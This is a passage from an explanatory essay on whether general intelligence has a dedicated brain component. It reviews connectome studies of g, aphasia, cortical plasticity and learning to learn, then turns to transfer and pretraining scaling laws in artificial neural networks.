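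*Network neuroscience theory* is more radical, because it locates general intelligence in the organisation of the whole brain. According to *Network Neuroscience Theory of Human Intelligence* (2017), familiar knowledge involves patterns of brain activity that are easy to reach, while new problems require ones that are hard to reach. A brain that can move into these patterns more easily should be more flexible.

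Ramsey Wilcox and colleagues tested four predictions of this theory in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026). They used scans of 831 young adults from the Human Connectome Project and combined two kinds of data. One kind traces the brain's wiring from the movement of water along nerve fibres, and the other records which regions become active together while a person rests. The predictions were that:

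- general intelligence would involve many networks, not a single one
- it would depend on weak connections over long distances
- it would depend on regions that can push the brain into states that are hard to reach, a property called *modal control*
- it would be higher in brains with a *small-world* structure, in which neighbouring regions form tight clusters but a signal can still cross the brain in few steps.

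The results supported all four. Petrova (2026) reports in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence* that the researchers also checked their findings in a separate sample of 145 people, and that models using connections across the whole brain predicted intelligence better than models limited to one network.

The last result is less surprising than it sounds, because a model that uses data from the whole brain has more information than one that uses data from only part of it. Since researchers estimate g from tests of vocabulary, memory and other abilities, connections that serve only one of these abilities could improve the prediction without being general. The study was also correlational, so it can't show that any of these features makes people more intelligent.

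### Small-world brains in other samples

The fourth prediction has failed in larger samples. In *Regional, But Not Brain-Wide, Graph Theoretic Metrics Are Robustly and Reproducibly Linked*, Molloy, Taxali and colleagues (2025) examined 5,937 young people and then 847 adults. Small-worldness and *global efficiency*, a measure of how few steps separate regions on average, had no meaningful relationship with general ability in either sample. According to the press report *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* (Petrova, 2026), the researchers tested nine whole-brain measures of this kind, and none predicted general ability, even in combination.

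Molloy and colleagues' 847 adults and Wilcox and colleagues' 831 all came from the Human Connectome Project, which has only about 1,200 participants, so more than 400 people must be in both samples. Differences between the participants can't easily explain why one study found an effect of small-worldness and the other didn't. The methods are a more likely explanation, because Molloy and colleagues used only resting activity, while Wilcox and colleagues combined it with the brain's wiring. Resting activity may be a poor guide to how the brain is organised when it works on a problem. But if the result depends on the kind of scan, it isn't yet a secure finding about intelligence.

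Measures of individual regions did better than measures of the whole network. In the study of young people, 15 of 16 regional measures were related to general ability. The most strongly related was how well a region was connected to others in its own cluster, although in some regions, such as the striatum, people with fewer of these connections tended to have higher ability. Together, the regional measures had 36 to 39% of the predictive power of a model that used all of the more than 87,000 connections. General ability could therefore be related to connections in many places without being related to any single property of the whole network.

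Another analysis, *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory and general intelligence*, covered four data sets with over 2,000 people in total. It also found no link between g and global efficiency or small-worldness, and even individual regions showed no consistent relationship with g across the data sets. *Structural-functional brain network coupling during cognitive demand reveals intelligence-relevant communication strategies* (Popp, Thiele and colleagues, 2025) predicted intelligence from how closely activity in each region follows the underlying wiring. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.18 when people were resting and 0.25 during a memory task. Combining seven tasks raised it to 0.27, or about 7% of the variance.

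### The wiring of nearly 39,000 brains

In *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026) used far more data. They mapped the connections between 85 brain regions in 38,824 people and kept 818 that they could identify consistently. For each connection, they estimated the number of fibre paths and two measures of the fibres' condition.

Depending on the measure, 73 to 85% of the regions and 40 to 53% of the connections were related to g. These lay in every lobe and in deep brain structures, and the pattern was similar on both sides. The individual effects were tiny. A one-standard-deviation difference in a single connection went with a difference of about 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations in g, or less than one IQ point. When the researchers added all the connections together to predict the scores of 18,642 people they had set aside,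 the predictions correlated with actual g at 0.13 to 0.26, so even the best explained only about 7% of the variance.

Buchanan and colleagues conclude that g depends less on isolated critical connections than on the overall condition of a large network. Their data are consistent with this but don't establish it. In a sample of 18,642, even a correlation of 0.02 is statistically significant, so a long list of significant regions doesn't mean each one matters much.

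Something that affects the whole brain could also make many connections look important. Taller people have longer bones throughout the body, so finger length probably correlates with performance among high jumpers, even though it doesn't help them jump. Brain size may have a similar effect here. The number of fibre paths correlated with brain volume at 0.80, and when the researchers corrected for the size of each region, the average relationship between a region and g fell from 0.10 to 0.03. They suggest that larger brains may help people because they contain more wiring, in which case this correction removes part of a real effect. The two measures of fibre condition were almost unrelated to brain size, so they are better evidence that wiring matters apart from brain size. But age or health could also affect the condition of fibres throughout the brain.

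Like factor analysis, these studies of healthy people miss any region that works equally well in everyone. Lesion studies can find such a region, but they provide little evidence about why one healthy person reasons better than another. General ability might therefore vary mostly with the size and condition of the whole brain, even if a few frontal regions are needed to solve new problems.

The two kinds of study also measure different abilities. Lesion studies usually test fluid intelligence, while most connection studies predict general intelligence (g). *Choosing explanation over performance* used connections within and between brain networks to predict both, and it predicted g best and fluid intelligence worst. *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences in human intelligence test performance* proposes a compromise that resembles Thomson's theory but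 replaces his elementary processes with temporary, overlapping groups of brain regions.

### Language as a general medium

People can use language to describe almost any subject, and many talk themselves through difficult tasks. Some philosophers and psychologists have therefore suggested that language makes human thought general. In Peter Carruthers's version of this view, separate modules deal with subjects such as space and colour, and sentences combine their outputs.

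Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson tested a similar idea in 1999. They hid an object in a corner of a rectangular room with one coloured wall, then spun people around with their eyes closed. Adults normally remembered where the object was relative to the coloured wall, such as to its left. When they had to repeat recorded speech during the task, they often ignored the colour and searched the opposite corner, which has the same shape. Clapping out a rhythm didn't have this effect. Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe later found that people could use the colour while repeating speech if they had clearer instructions, so language may just have been a convenient way to remember the location.

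*Aphasia*, the loss of language after brain damage, provides a more direct test. If language is the medium of general thought, people with severe aphasia should be unable to reason about anything complicated. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men whose grammar was so impaired that they couldn't reliably distinguish "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man". They could still do subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, and calculations with brackets. Varley and Michael Siegal had already described a man with severe aphasia who could work out what another person would falsely believe.

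In 2018 Woolgar, Duncan, Fedorenko and Facundo Manes compared damage to the language system with damage to the multiple-demand network in 80 patients. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted lower fluid intelligence, but damage to language regions did not. The pattern reversed for verbal fluency (how many suitable words a person can produce in a short time). This is close to the double dissociation that would identify a component for solving unfamiliar problems. It is also the best evidence for Duncan's network, because the two systems have adjacent regions in the frontal lobe, so a general effect of frontal damage would be unlikely to produce both results.

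Many people with aphasia do badly on reasoning tests, but this doesn't establish that reasoning requires grammar. A large stroke can damage language regions and their neighbours together, so the poor reasoning has several possible explanations. Good reasoning in a patient with almost no grammar is harder for the theory to explain, though its defenders can reply that even severe aphasia may leave some inner language intact. The 2022 study by Cipolotti and colleagues provides no evidence on this point because it excluded people who had serious difficulty naming things.

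The patients had also used language normally for decades before they became ill. Their cases show that an adult can do arithmetic without much language, but the patients probably learned it from people who explained it. Language may help people develop a way of thinking that they can later use without it. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found evidence for this role in development when they studied deaf people in Nicaragua, where a new sign language emerged in the late twentieth century. Adults who had learned an early form of it, with few signs for mental states, were poor at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. Their performance improved after they learned more of these signs.

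### Performing new tasks and learning them

The evidence from damage to the multiple-demand network has a similar limitation. Puzzles such as Raven's matrices are new to the person taking the test, so they measure more than practiced skills. But each puzzle takes at most a few minutes, so the score measures how well someone applies what she already knows to an unfamiliar problem, not how quickly she would improve over a month of practice.

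A person's ability to solve new problems is a poor guide to whether she can retain what she learns from them. Henry Molaison, who lost much of both hippocampi in an operation in 1953, kept a normal IQ but could learn hardly any new facts. In Tschentscher's experiment, by contrast, people with lower scores learned all the rules but sometimes failed to apply them.

There is some evidence that the multiple-demand network contributes to learning. In 2005 Jason Chein and Walter Schneider reviewed scans of people practising various tasks and found that activity in a similar set of frontal and parietal regions usually fell as people improved. The network may guide performance while a task is unfamiliar, then matter less as other regions take over. If so, damage to it should make the first attempts at a new skill worse, and might also slow later progress. Falling activity can't establish that the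 network helps people learn, because an easier task needs less attention whether or not attention helped the person learn it.

Damage in adulthood is also weak evidence about what a child needs to become a general learner, and some children recover many abilities after losing an entire hemisphere. To find out what the network contributes to learning in adults, researchers could teach patients several unrelated skills over a few weeks and measure how quickly they improve, adjusting for lower starting scores. If damage to the network slowed progress in every skill, and equal damage elsewhere did not, that would be much stronger evidence for a general learning component than a low score on a puzzle test.

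## Does the brain use one learning process everywhere?

If the whole brain learns in the same way, there may be no special region for general learning. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed something close to this for the *cortex*, the brain's folded outer layer, which is a few millimetres thick.

### Mountcastle's proposal

In the 1950s, Mountcastle lowered electrodes straight down through the cortex of cats and found that the cells along one track tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. He called these groups of cells *columns*. As *The life of the cortical column* describes, he later suggested that the entire cortex consists of columns that all process their inputs in the same way. Regions would then differ mainly in where their inputs come from and where their outputs go. He wrote that there was "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor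 cortex". Similarly, the visual cortex would be visual only because it receives signals from the eyes.

If Mountcastle was right, human generality comes from a learning process shared throughout the cortex rather than from one region. Each part of the cortex would learn whatever patterns its input contained, and a child could learn both grammar and arithmetic because the same process works on both.

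A common circuit wouldn't guarantee a common learning rule, because identical circuits could change with experience in different ways. A common circuit wouldn't guarantee transfer between skills either.

### How uniform is the cortex?

Mountcastle relied partly on a count that found about 110 neurons in a tiny column of tissue almost anywhere in the cortex. The primary visual cortex of primates was an exception, with more than twice as many. In 2008 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that the number of neurons beneath a square millimetre of cortex varies about threefold between primate species.

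Anatomists usually divide the cortex into six layers, but *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit* notes that this scheme does not fit a considerable number of areas. The motor cortex, for instance, has hardly any visible fourth layer, the layer that receives most sensory input in other regions. Columns also lack clear boundaries in most of the cortex. Many researchers now refer instead to a *canonical microcircuit*, a repeated pattern of connections between layers with no fixed borders. According to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, this pattern was derived from the visual cortex of cats, and it is still unclear how much it varies between species.

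The cortex isn't completely uniform, but it could still use one learning process throughout. Engineers use the same training procedure for artificial networks with layers of very different sizes. Differences between cortical areas might make one better at holding information for several seconds and another better at detecting fine detail, even if both learned by the same rule.

However, most of the brain's neurons are outside the cortex, in the cerebellum, which has a very different circuit. Kenji Doya suggested in 1999 that the cerebellum learns from errors, the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain) from rewards, and the cortex from regularities in its input. This division is probably too neat, since rewards also affect the cortex, but it illustrates why a single learning rule for the whole brain seems unlikely.

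### Ferrets with rerouted vision

One way to test Mountcastle's proposal is to give a region input it doesn't normally receive. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex.

In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to lines at a particular angle, and neighbouring cells usually prefer similar angles. The preferred angles form a map with many *pinwheels*, points around which all the angles meet. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found such a map in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets. Individual cells were as selective as those in a normal visual cortex, but the map was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5. The long-range connections had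 also become more like those of visual cortex, though some differences remained.

Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then tested whether ferrets could use this cortex to see. They rewired one hemisphere and trained the animals to respond one way to sounds and another way to lights. During training, the lights appeared only where the normal hemisphere would process them. When a light later appeared where only the rewired pathway would process it, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, report that the ferrets lost this ability when the rewired auditory cortex was destroyed.

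Makin and Krakauer accept this result but deny that the auditory cortex acquired a new function. They point out that detecting a light doesn't require a map of angles. They also suggest that the auditory cortex could handle vision only because its circuit already resembled that of the visual cortex, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, might have failed to do so.

Their first objection seems too strong, because the ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, though less well than with normal vision. In a similar experiment, some rewired hamsters learned to tell striped patterns apart after losing their visual cortex. The second objection supports a limited version of Mountcastle's proposal, in which the primary sensory areas perform the same operation on whatever input they receive. Nobody has shown that the whole cortex does this.

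Mao and Pallas (2013), in *Cross-Modal Plasticity Results in Increased Inhibition in Primary Auditory Cortical Areas*, report that rerouting visual input to the auditory cortex also disrupted its tuning to sounds and its map of sound frequencies. According to MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, Sur thought his results showed enormous flexibility within genetic limits.

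### The visual cortex of people born blind

Blindness from birth provides a more natural version of this experiment in humans. In people born blind, the "visual" cortex responds to touch and sound. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews two kinds of response that have different implications for Mountcastle's proposal.

Some brain areas perform the same task with input from a different sense. An area that normally responds to visual motion also responds to moving sounds, and one that normally responds to the sight of faces also responds when blind people explore faces by touch. This suggests that each area is suited to a particular task before any visual experience, perhaps because of its connections.

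Parts of the visual cortex also respond to things that have little to do with vision. Some respond more strongly to sentences with complicated grammar, and people with stronger responses do better on grammatical tasks. Some respond to the difficulty of arithmetic or to demands on cognitive control, much as the multiple-demand network does. If these parts contribute to performance, then tissue that would normally process images can help with abstract problems instead, and a region's function depends heavily on its inputs.

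Makin and Krakauer think blindness probably amplifies signals that are already present in sighted people. They also question the causal evidence. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille. But the same pulses did less harm over the brain's touch area, which is odd for a task that depends on touch. The effects of a pulse can also spread to connected regions.

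Xiao and colleagues reply that amplification alone doesn't seem to explain why activity depends on grammar or the difficulty of a calculation. This is a reasonable objection, but an area could receive signals that vary with difficulty without helping to solve the problem. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has conclusively demonstrated an entirely new computation in the visual cortex of blind people.

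The visual cortex also keeps some of its organisation without vision. Even in people born without eyes, connections between visual areas follow the layout of the missing retina. Makin and Krakauer describe children as old as 12 who could see some things immediately after surgeons removed their congenital cataracts. These children were even susceptible to a common visual illusion, which would be surprising if other functions had taken over their visual cortex. Some effects of blindness remain, though. Sourav, Kekunnaya and colleagues (2024), in *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery*, found that sounds still reduced the earliest visual responses in people who had gained sight after being born blind.

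### Growing up with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy in children. *Hemihydranencephaly* describes a study of 71 such children, with an average age of about seven, whose cognitive performance changed little after the operation. However, the affected hemisphere has often been malfunctioning for years before surgery, so the other may already have taken over much of its work.

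Outcomes also vary greatly. Among the patients in *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy*, 26% had significant cognitive impairment at their last check-up, while two had finished university. Some studies miss the worst outcomes. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* excluded nine of 34 patients because they couldn't complete the scans.

Even good recoveries are often incomplete. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) describes six children who were between four and eight when surgeons disconnected their left hemisphere, the one that usually dominates in language. Their verbal comprehension returned to normal within three to eight years, but they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and listing words of a given kind. Patients with one hemisphere also recognise faces and words less accurately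 than other people, although their average accuracy is above 80%.

These cases show that one hemisphere can support learning in many domains. They support Mountcastle's view less than they seem to, because the remaining hemisphere has a counterpart to almost every region the child lost. Makin and Krakauer point out that the right hemisphere already does some language processing in most people. If the brain had a dedicated component for general learning, with a copy in each hemisphere, a child who lost one copy could still use the other.

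Early damage to a smaller area can have permanent effects. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Their basic cognitive abilities were normal, but they were severely impaired in social behaviour and didn't take account of the future consequences of their decisions. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that any part of a young cortex can learn the functions of any other part.

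### Could a purely general learner have evolved?

The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that natural selection wouldn't have produced a mind with only general learning mechanisms. They think the mind consists mostly of specialised mechanisms for problems our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as choosing mates and detecting cheats. This view is called *massive modularity*.

One of their arguments is that an animal has too many possible sequences of behaviour to try them all. If it can do ten things at each of ten moments, it has ten billion. It also needs to tell success from failure, and the criteria differ between domains, since a good way to choose food is not a good way to choose a mate. And some facts are almost impossible to learn from one lifetime's experience. Inbreeding makes some children less healthy, for example, but a young person can't discover this by experiment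 in time to benefit.

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accept that people couldn't have evolved as nothing but general problem solvers, but argue that evolved motives can supply the goals that such a problem solver would lack. A hungry child has a reason to ignore most possible actions and can tell when a solution has worked, but can still find food in many ways, including ones that no ancestor tried. They also describe an experiment in which meat hung from a perch on a long string. Some ravens worked out how to pull up the string with the beak and hold each loop with a foot, although ravens had presumably not evolved to deal with meat on strings.

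Cosmides and Tooby therefore have a good argument against a learner with no goals or biases, as the no-free-lunch theorems would lead us to expect, but a weaker one against a single general learning process guided by innate motives. The inbreeding example does require something more specific, but that might be an aversion to mating with people one grew up with, rather than a separate way of learning.

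### Innate preferences and early wiring

In 1966, an experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed that animals can learn some associations more easily than others. Rats drank flavoured water while lights flashed and a device clicked. Those that then became ill avoided the flavour afterwards, but not the lights and clicks. Those that received an electric shock did the reverse. All the rats had experienced the same signals, so a process that learned every pairing equally easily would not produce this result. The same learning rule could still operate in both cases if the relevant connections were stronger from the start.

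Human newborns have almost no experience of faces, yet they tend to follow face-like patterns with their eyes. They may simply prefer patterns with more detail in the upper half, but this preference ensures that they look at faces and learn about them.

Experience also affects how the brain responds to faces. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported on monkeys raised by keepers who wore masks, so the animals never saw a face. The monkeys didn't develop the usual face-selective patches, but they did develop patches that responded to hands, which they had seen. Early wiring may determine where a face patch can form, but the monkeys needed to see faces for one to develop.

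### Modules as a result of learning

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued in the 1990s that modules could be products of development, a view called *neuroconstructivism*. A baby might start with small differences between brain regions, such as how quickly cells respond. One region would then be slightly better at processing speech, so it would process more speech and become still better at it. An adult could end up with a specialised language system that no one is born with.

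In *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), Jeffrey Elman, Karmiloff-Smith and four co-authors argued that genes probably do not specify detailed knowledge through precise connections in the cortex. They thought genes more often influence a region's general architecture or the timing of its development. A model by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto shows how differences in architecture could produce specialisation. Several small artificial networks with different structures competed to learn both what an object was and where it was, and the designers did not assign either task to a particular network. The simplest network took over the location task, which it could learn more easily, and a more complex one took over identification.

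Reading is good evidence that people can acquire a specialised brain region. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for a reading module to have evolved, yet literate adults have an area in the left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* reports that repeated scans of the same children showed this response developing in areas that had previously responded most strongly to images of tools or limbs. But the location isn't arbitrary. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and colleagues found that children's brain connections at about age five, before they could read, predicted where their word area would be at eight.

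Karmiloff-Smith also questioned evidence from genetic disorders. Adults with Williams syndrome usually have much better language than number skills, which some researchers took as a sign that genes had damaged one module and spared another. But when Sarah Paterson, Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues compared infants with Williams syndrome and infants with Down syndrome, those with Williams syndrome did better on a number task and no better on vocabulary. This differed from the adult pattern, so researchers couldn't infer infants' abilities from those of adults. A specialised region in the adult brain is therefore weak evidence that the region was specialised at birth, though this doesn't show that all modules are learned.

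### Harlow's learning sets

People and animals can also become better at learning. The American psychologist Harry Harlow showed this in 1949 with eight monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects and could lift one of them. Food was always under the same object, whose position changed at random between left and right. After a number of trials, Harlow introduced a new pair of objects, and he gave the monkeys 344 pairs in all.

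On the first trial of each problem, even an experienced monkey has to guess, so it is right about half the time. On the early problems, the monkeys were only slightly better than chance on the second trial and improved gradually over many more. By the end, they usually needed only one trial to learn a problem, and chose correctly on about 97% of second trials. They had apparently learned to keep choosing an object if it hid food and to switch if it didn't. Harlow called this acquired ability a *learning set*.

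Harlow also tested monkeys with large parts of the cortex missing. Those that had formed learning sets did better on new problems than intact monkeys without this experience, so relevant experience could matter more than a complete brain. But every problem required the monkeys to learn which of two objects hid food. They became very efficient at this, and there is no reason to think they also became better at climbing or recognising calls.

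### The prefrontal cortex and learning to learn

Jane Wang, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018 that the prefrontal cortex learns to learn in two stages. They trained an artificial network on many related problems, slightly adjusting its weights according to whether each reward was larger or smaller than expected. In the brain, dopamine carries a similar signal. The network also fed its own activity back into itself, so it could retain information about recent choices and rewards.

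Wang and colleagues trained a network on a version of Harlow's task, and slow changes to its weights taught it a fast strategy. When they froze the weights, the network still solved new problems after one trial, because its activity recorded which object had been rewarded. This resembles in-context learning in language models. Learning to learn emerged from an ordinary learning rule, a network with memory and a series of related problems, so the researchers didn't need to add a special part for it.

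The model shows how the prefrontal cortex could work, and later animal experiments offer some support. Ryoma Hattori, Takaki Komiyama and colleagues (2023) trained mice to choose between two options whose chances of reward kept changing. Over many sessions, the mice became better at adjusting to the changes. Blocking the strengthening of connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, prevented this improvement. The same block didn't stop experienced mice from adjusting their choices from trial to trial, but switching off the region's activity impaired this adjustment. This is what the model predicts if changes in connections build the strategy and activity carries it out.

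In 2007 Philip Browning, Alexander Easton and David Gaffan studied monkeys that had already formed a learning set, using lesions to disconnect the frontal cortex from the area used to recognise objects. The monkeys could still learn which object in a new pair hid food, but they lost the advantage of their earlier experience and learned about as slowly as beginners.

### Reusing structure in the hippocampus

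Other researchers study how the brain represents what related tasks have in common. For example, in any city with a regular grid, someone who walks one block north, east, south and then west will return to the starting point. A visitor who knows this can use it in a new grid city without having seen its buildings.

In 2020, James Whittington, Timothy Behrens and colleagues built a model in which cells in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, represent positions within a general structure such as a grid. The hippocampus links each position to what is there, such as a church or a café. In a new city, the model keeps the structure and learns new links. The same mechanism works for family trees and rankings as well as for navigation.

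In 2022, Veronika Samborska and colleagues compared the hippocampus with the prefrontal cortex in mice. The mice solved a series of problems that had the same rules but different arrangements of nose-poke ports, and they improved from one problem to the next. Prefrontal cells responded similarly across problems, whereas the responses of hippocampal cells depended more on the arrangement. This suggests that the prefrontal cortex holds more of the common structure and the hippocampus applies it to the current situation. Hristos Courellis and colleagues reported in 2024 that hippocampal cells in human patients represented the hidden rules of a task more abstractly once the patients had learned to make inferences from them.

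The hippocampus is a poor candidate for a component dedicated to general learning, because Henry Molaison still improved over several days at drawing while looking in a mirror after damage to his hippocampus. The prefrontal cortex is a better candidate. After an operation, Browning's monkeys could still learn, but they no longer benefited from having learned to learn. However, they had practised only one kind of problem, and the operation cut off a large part of the frontal lobe from one source of information. Even if the same prefrontal circuit speeds up learning in other domains, it might have acquired this role through experience, as the network did in Wang's model.

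## How does transfer arise in machine learning?

Practice at one skill rarely makes people much better at a very different one. Artificial networks often benefit more from earlier training. Transfer is also easier to study in them, because a researcher can copy part of what one network has learned into another, then train a network of the same design from scratch for comparison.

### Reusing features

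A *feature* is a property of the input that a network has learned to detect, such as an edge in a photograph. Each layer builds more complex features from those in the layer below. If two tasks need some of the same features, a network that has learned the first task has already learned part of what the second requires.

Engineers usually pretrain a network on a task with plenty of data, then replace its last layer or layers, which are specific to that task, with new ones that have random weights. When they train the network on the target task, they can *freeze* the remaining pretrained weights, so that only the new layers change, or *fine-tune* them along with the new layers. To measure transfer, they compare the network's performance with that of a network of the same design trained only on the target task. Transfer is negative if the pretrained network does worse.

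Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested transfer one layer at a time. They randomly split ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of network A, froze them, and trained new layers above them on B. The first two layers worked about as well for B as layers trained on B, but accuracy fell when they copied more.

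Part of this fall occurred because cutting the network separated neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other. When the copied layers came from network B and the rest were retrained on B, with no change of task, accuracy still dropped if the cut was near the middle. The new upper layers couldn't rediscover the right combination. Near the top of the network this problem mostly disappeared, and accuracy fell mainly because the copied features were too specialised to A.

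The random halves were similar, since both contained cats and dogs. When the researchers put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other, the loss from freezing all the copied layers rose from 8% to 25%. Features from a distant task were still much better than random ones. Three or more frozen layers of random weights reduced accuracy almost to chance.

Yosinski and colleagues trained a network on one half of a photograph dataset (A), then copied some of its layers into a network to be trained on the other half (B). Fine-tuning the copied layers on B beat training from scratch by an average of 1.6%, even though B had about 645,000 photographs to learn from. Networks given the same extra training time on B alone didn't improve in this way, so the benefit came from having learned A. The researchers measured a feature's generality by how well it works for a second task, so the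 same feature can be general for one pair of tasks and specific for another.

### How much data is pretraining worth?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of data. They trained transformers to predict computer code in the language Python, either from scratch or after pretraining on English text. Suppose a pretrained network reaches a certain error after seeing 1 million characters of Python, and an identical network without pretraining needs 50 million. Pretraining was then worth 49 million characters. When Python data were scarce, this quantity followed a simple formula:

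D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β.

D_T is the *effective data transferred*, the number of extra characters of Python that the network without pretraining would have needed. D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning. N is the number of parameters in the network, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and positions in the text. Fitting the formula to the experiments on transfer from English to Python gives the constants k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

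For a network with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^α is about 9.7 and N^β is about 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 140 million characters. That is about 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues read a multiple of about 1,000 from their graph, so the formula's result is too low by a factor of about two. This error is tolerable for a fit that covers networks and datasets of very different sizes.

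Ten times as much Python would raise D_T by only half, and the ratio would fall from 475 to about 72. Pretraining therefore matters most when there is little data for the target task. A network with ten times as many parameters would get about 2.4 times as much from pretraining.

Some of the English text might have contained Python, which would make the transfer look larger than it was. To check, the researchers added as much Python to the text as the networks already seemed to have learned from. If hidden Python had explained the effect, this should have doubled the effective data. It increased the effective data by a factor of 4.5, so most of the original effect was probably real transfer.

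Pretraining harmed the smallest networks when Python data was plentiful. Even with far more of it than they needed, they never caught up with networks of the same size trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*, because the weights seem to have set in a form that suits the pretraining data. They didn't investigate whether better training settings would have prevented it.

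The formula has no term for the amount of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) instead fits the error to

(G + A × p^(−α)) × f^(−β) + E,

where p is the amount of pretraining data and f the amount of fine-tuning data (α and β are new constants here). E is the error that no amount of data removes. More pretraining shrinks the term with A in it but leaves G unchanged. If two tasks have little in common, G is large compared with A, and only data from the target task will help much.

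Lower prediction error doesn't always mean better performance. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Isik and colleagues in which more pretraining could reduce a translation model's error without consistently improving its translations.

Other researchers have looked for similar laws outside language. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applied the 2021 formula to networks that interpret heart traces. Pretraining reduced the data needed for all six target tasks, especially those that closely resembled the pretraining. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026), a particle physics study, changing the mix of pretraining data lowered the error at every model size, and larger models benefited more. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) divided training between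 types of scan according to how much each helped the others rather than how many scans were available, and error then fell faster as training continued. The general idea of the 2021 law has therefore held up fairly well, but its constants describe one pair of datasets and can't measure how general transformers are.

### Transfer between unlike domains

English and Python share some words, but in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tried tasks that don't involve language. They froze the layers that do most of the computation in GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. For each new task, they trained only the input and output layers and a few small sets of adjustable values. With photographs, these trained parts made up less than 0.1% of the network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for frozen networks with different kinds of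 pretraining.

| Pretraining | Handwritten digits | Photographs | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 98.0 | 68.2 | 12.7 |
| Photographs | 97.8 | 72.5 | 7.5 |
| Memorising strings of bits | 97.8 | 62.6 | 7.8 |
| None (random weights) | 91.7 | 61.7 | 9.3 |

With 1,195 possible folds, 12.7% accuracy is far better than chance. Training on English helped on all three tasks, but training on bit memorisation helped just as much with digits, so the benefit on digits had little to do with language.

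Lu and colleagues also reported that the frozen language model performed about as well as a transformer trained fully on each task. *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that this was an artefact of poorly chosen *learning rates*, which set how much each training step changes the weights. With better learning rates, language pretraining matched or beat training from scratch on every task, but only if the whole network was fine-tuned. Language pretraining did help with other kinds of data, but GPT-2 hadn't learned a procedure that could be applied unchanged to any of them.

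More recent experiments test transfer in the opposite direction, from meaningless data to language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated sequences of 12-by-12 grids in which each cell had one of ten states. A small random network computed each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Every sequence had its own rule, so a transformer could predict the next grid only by inferring the rule from earlier grids.

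The transformers trained briefly on these grids, then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. They reached a given level of error up to 1.6 times faster than transformers trained from scratch, and in the main comparisons their final *perplexity*, a measure of uncertainty about the next word fragment, was 4 to 6% lower. Training first on the grids even worked better than training first on ten times as much ordinary text. Reasoning improved less consistently. On school mathematics, the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%, and results on a standard programming test did not improve significantly.

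*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on networks with up to 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Lee's largest. The main warm-up used sequences of interleaved brackets. In networks with 3 billion parameters, it raised the average score on ten language benchmarks by 1.3 points, and a warm-up on grids like Lee's raised it by 1.2. In a longer run, a network with the bracket warm-up scored slightly higher after 63 billion word fragments than one without it did after 84 billion. A warm-up on ordinary text had almost no effect. At 7 billion parameters the average gain was only 0.6 points, though those networks were trained on less text relative to their size.

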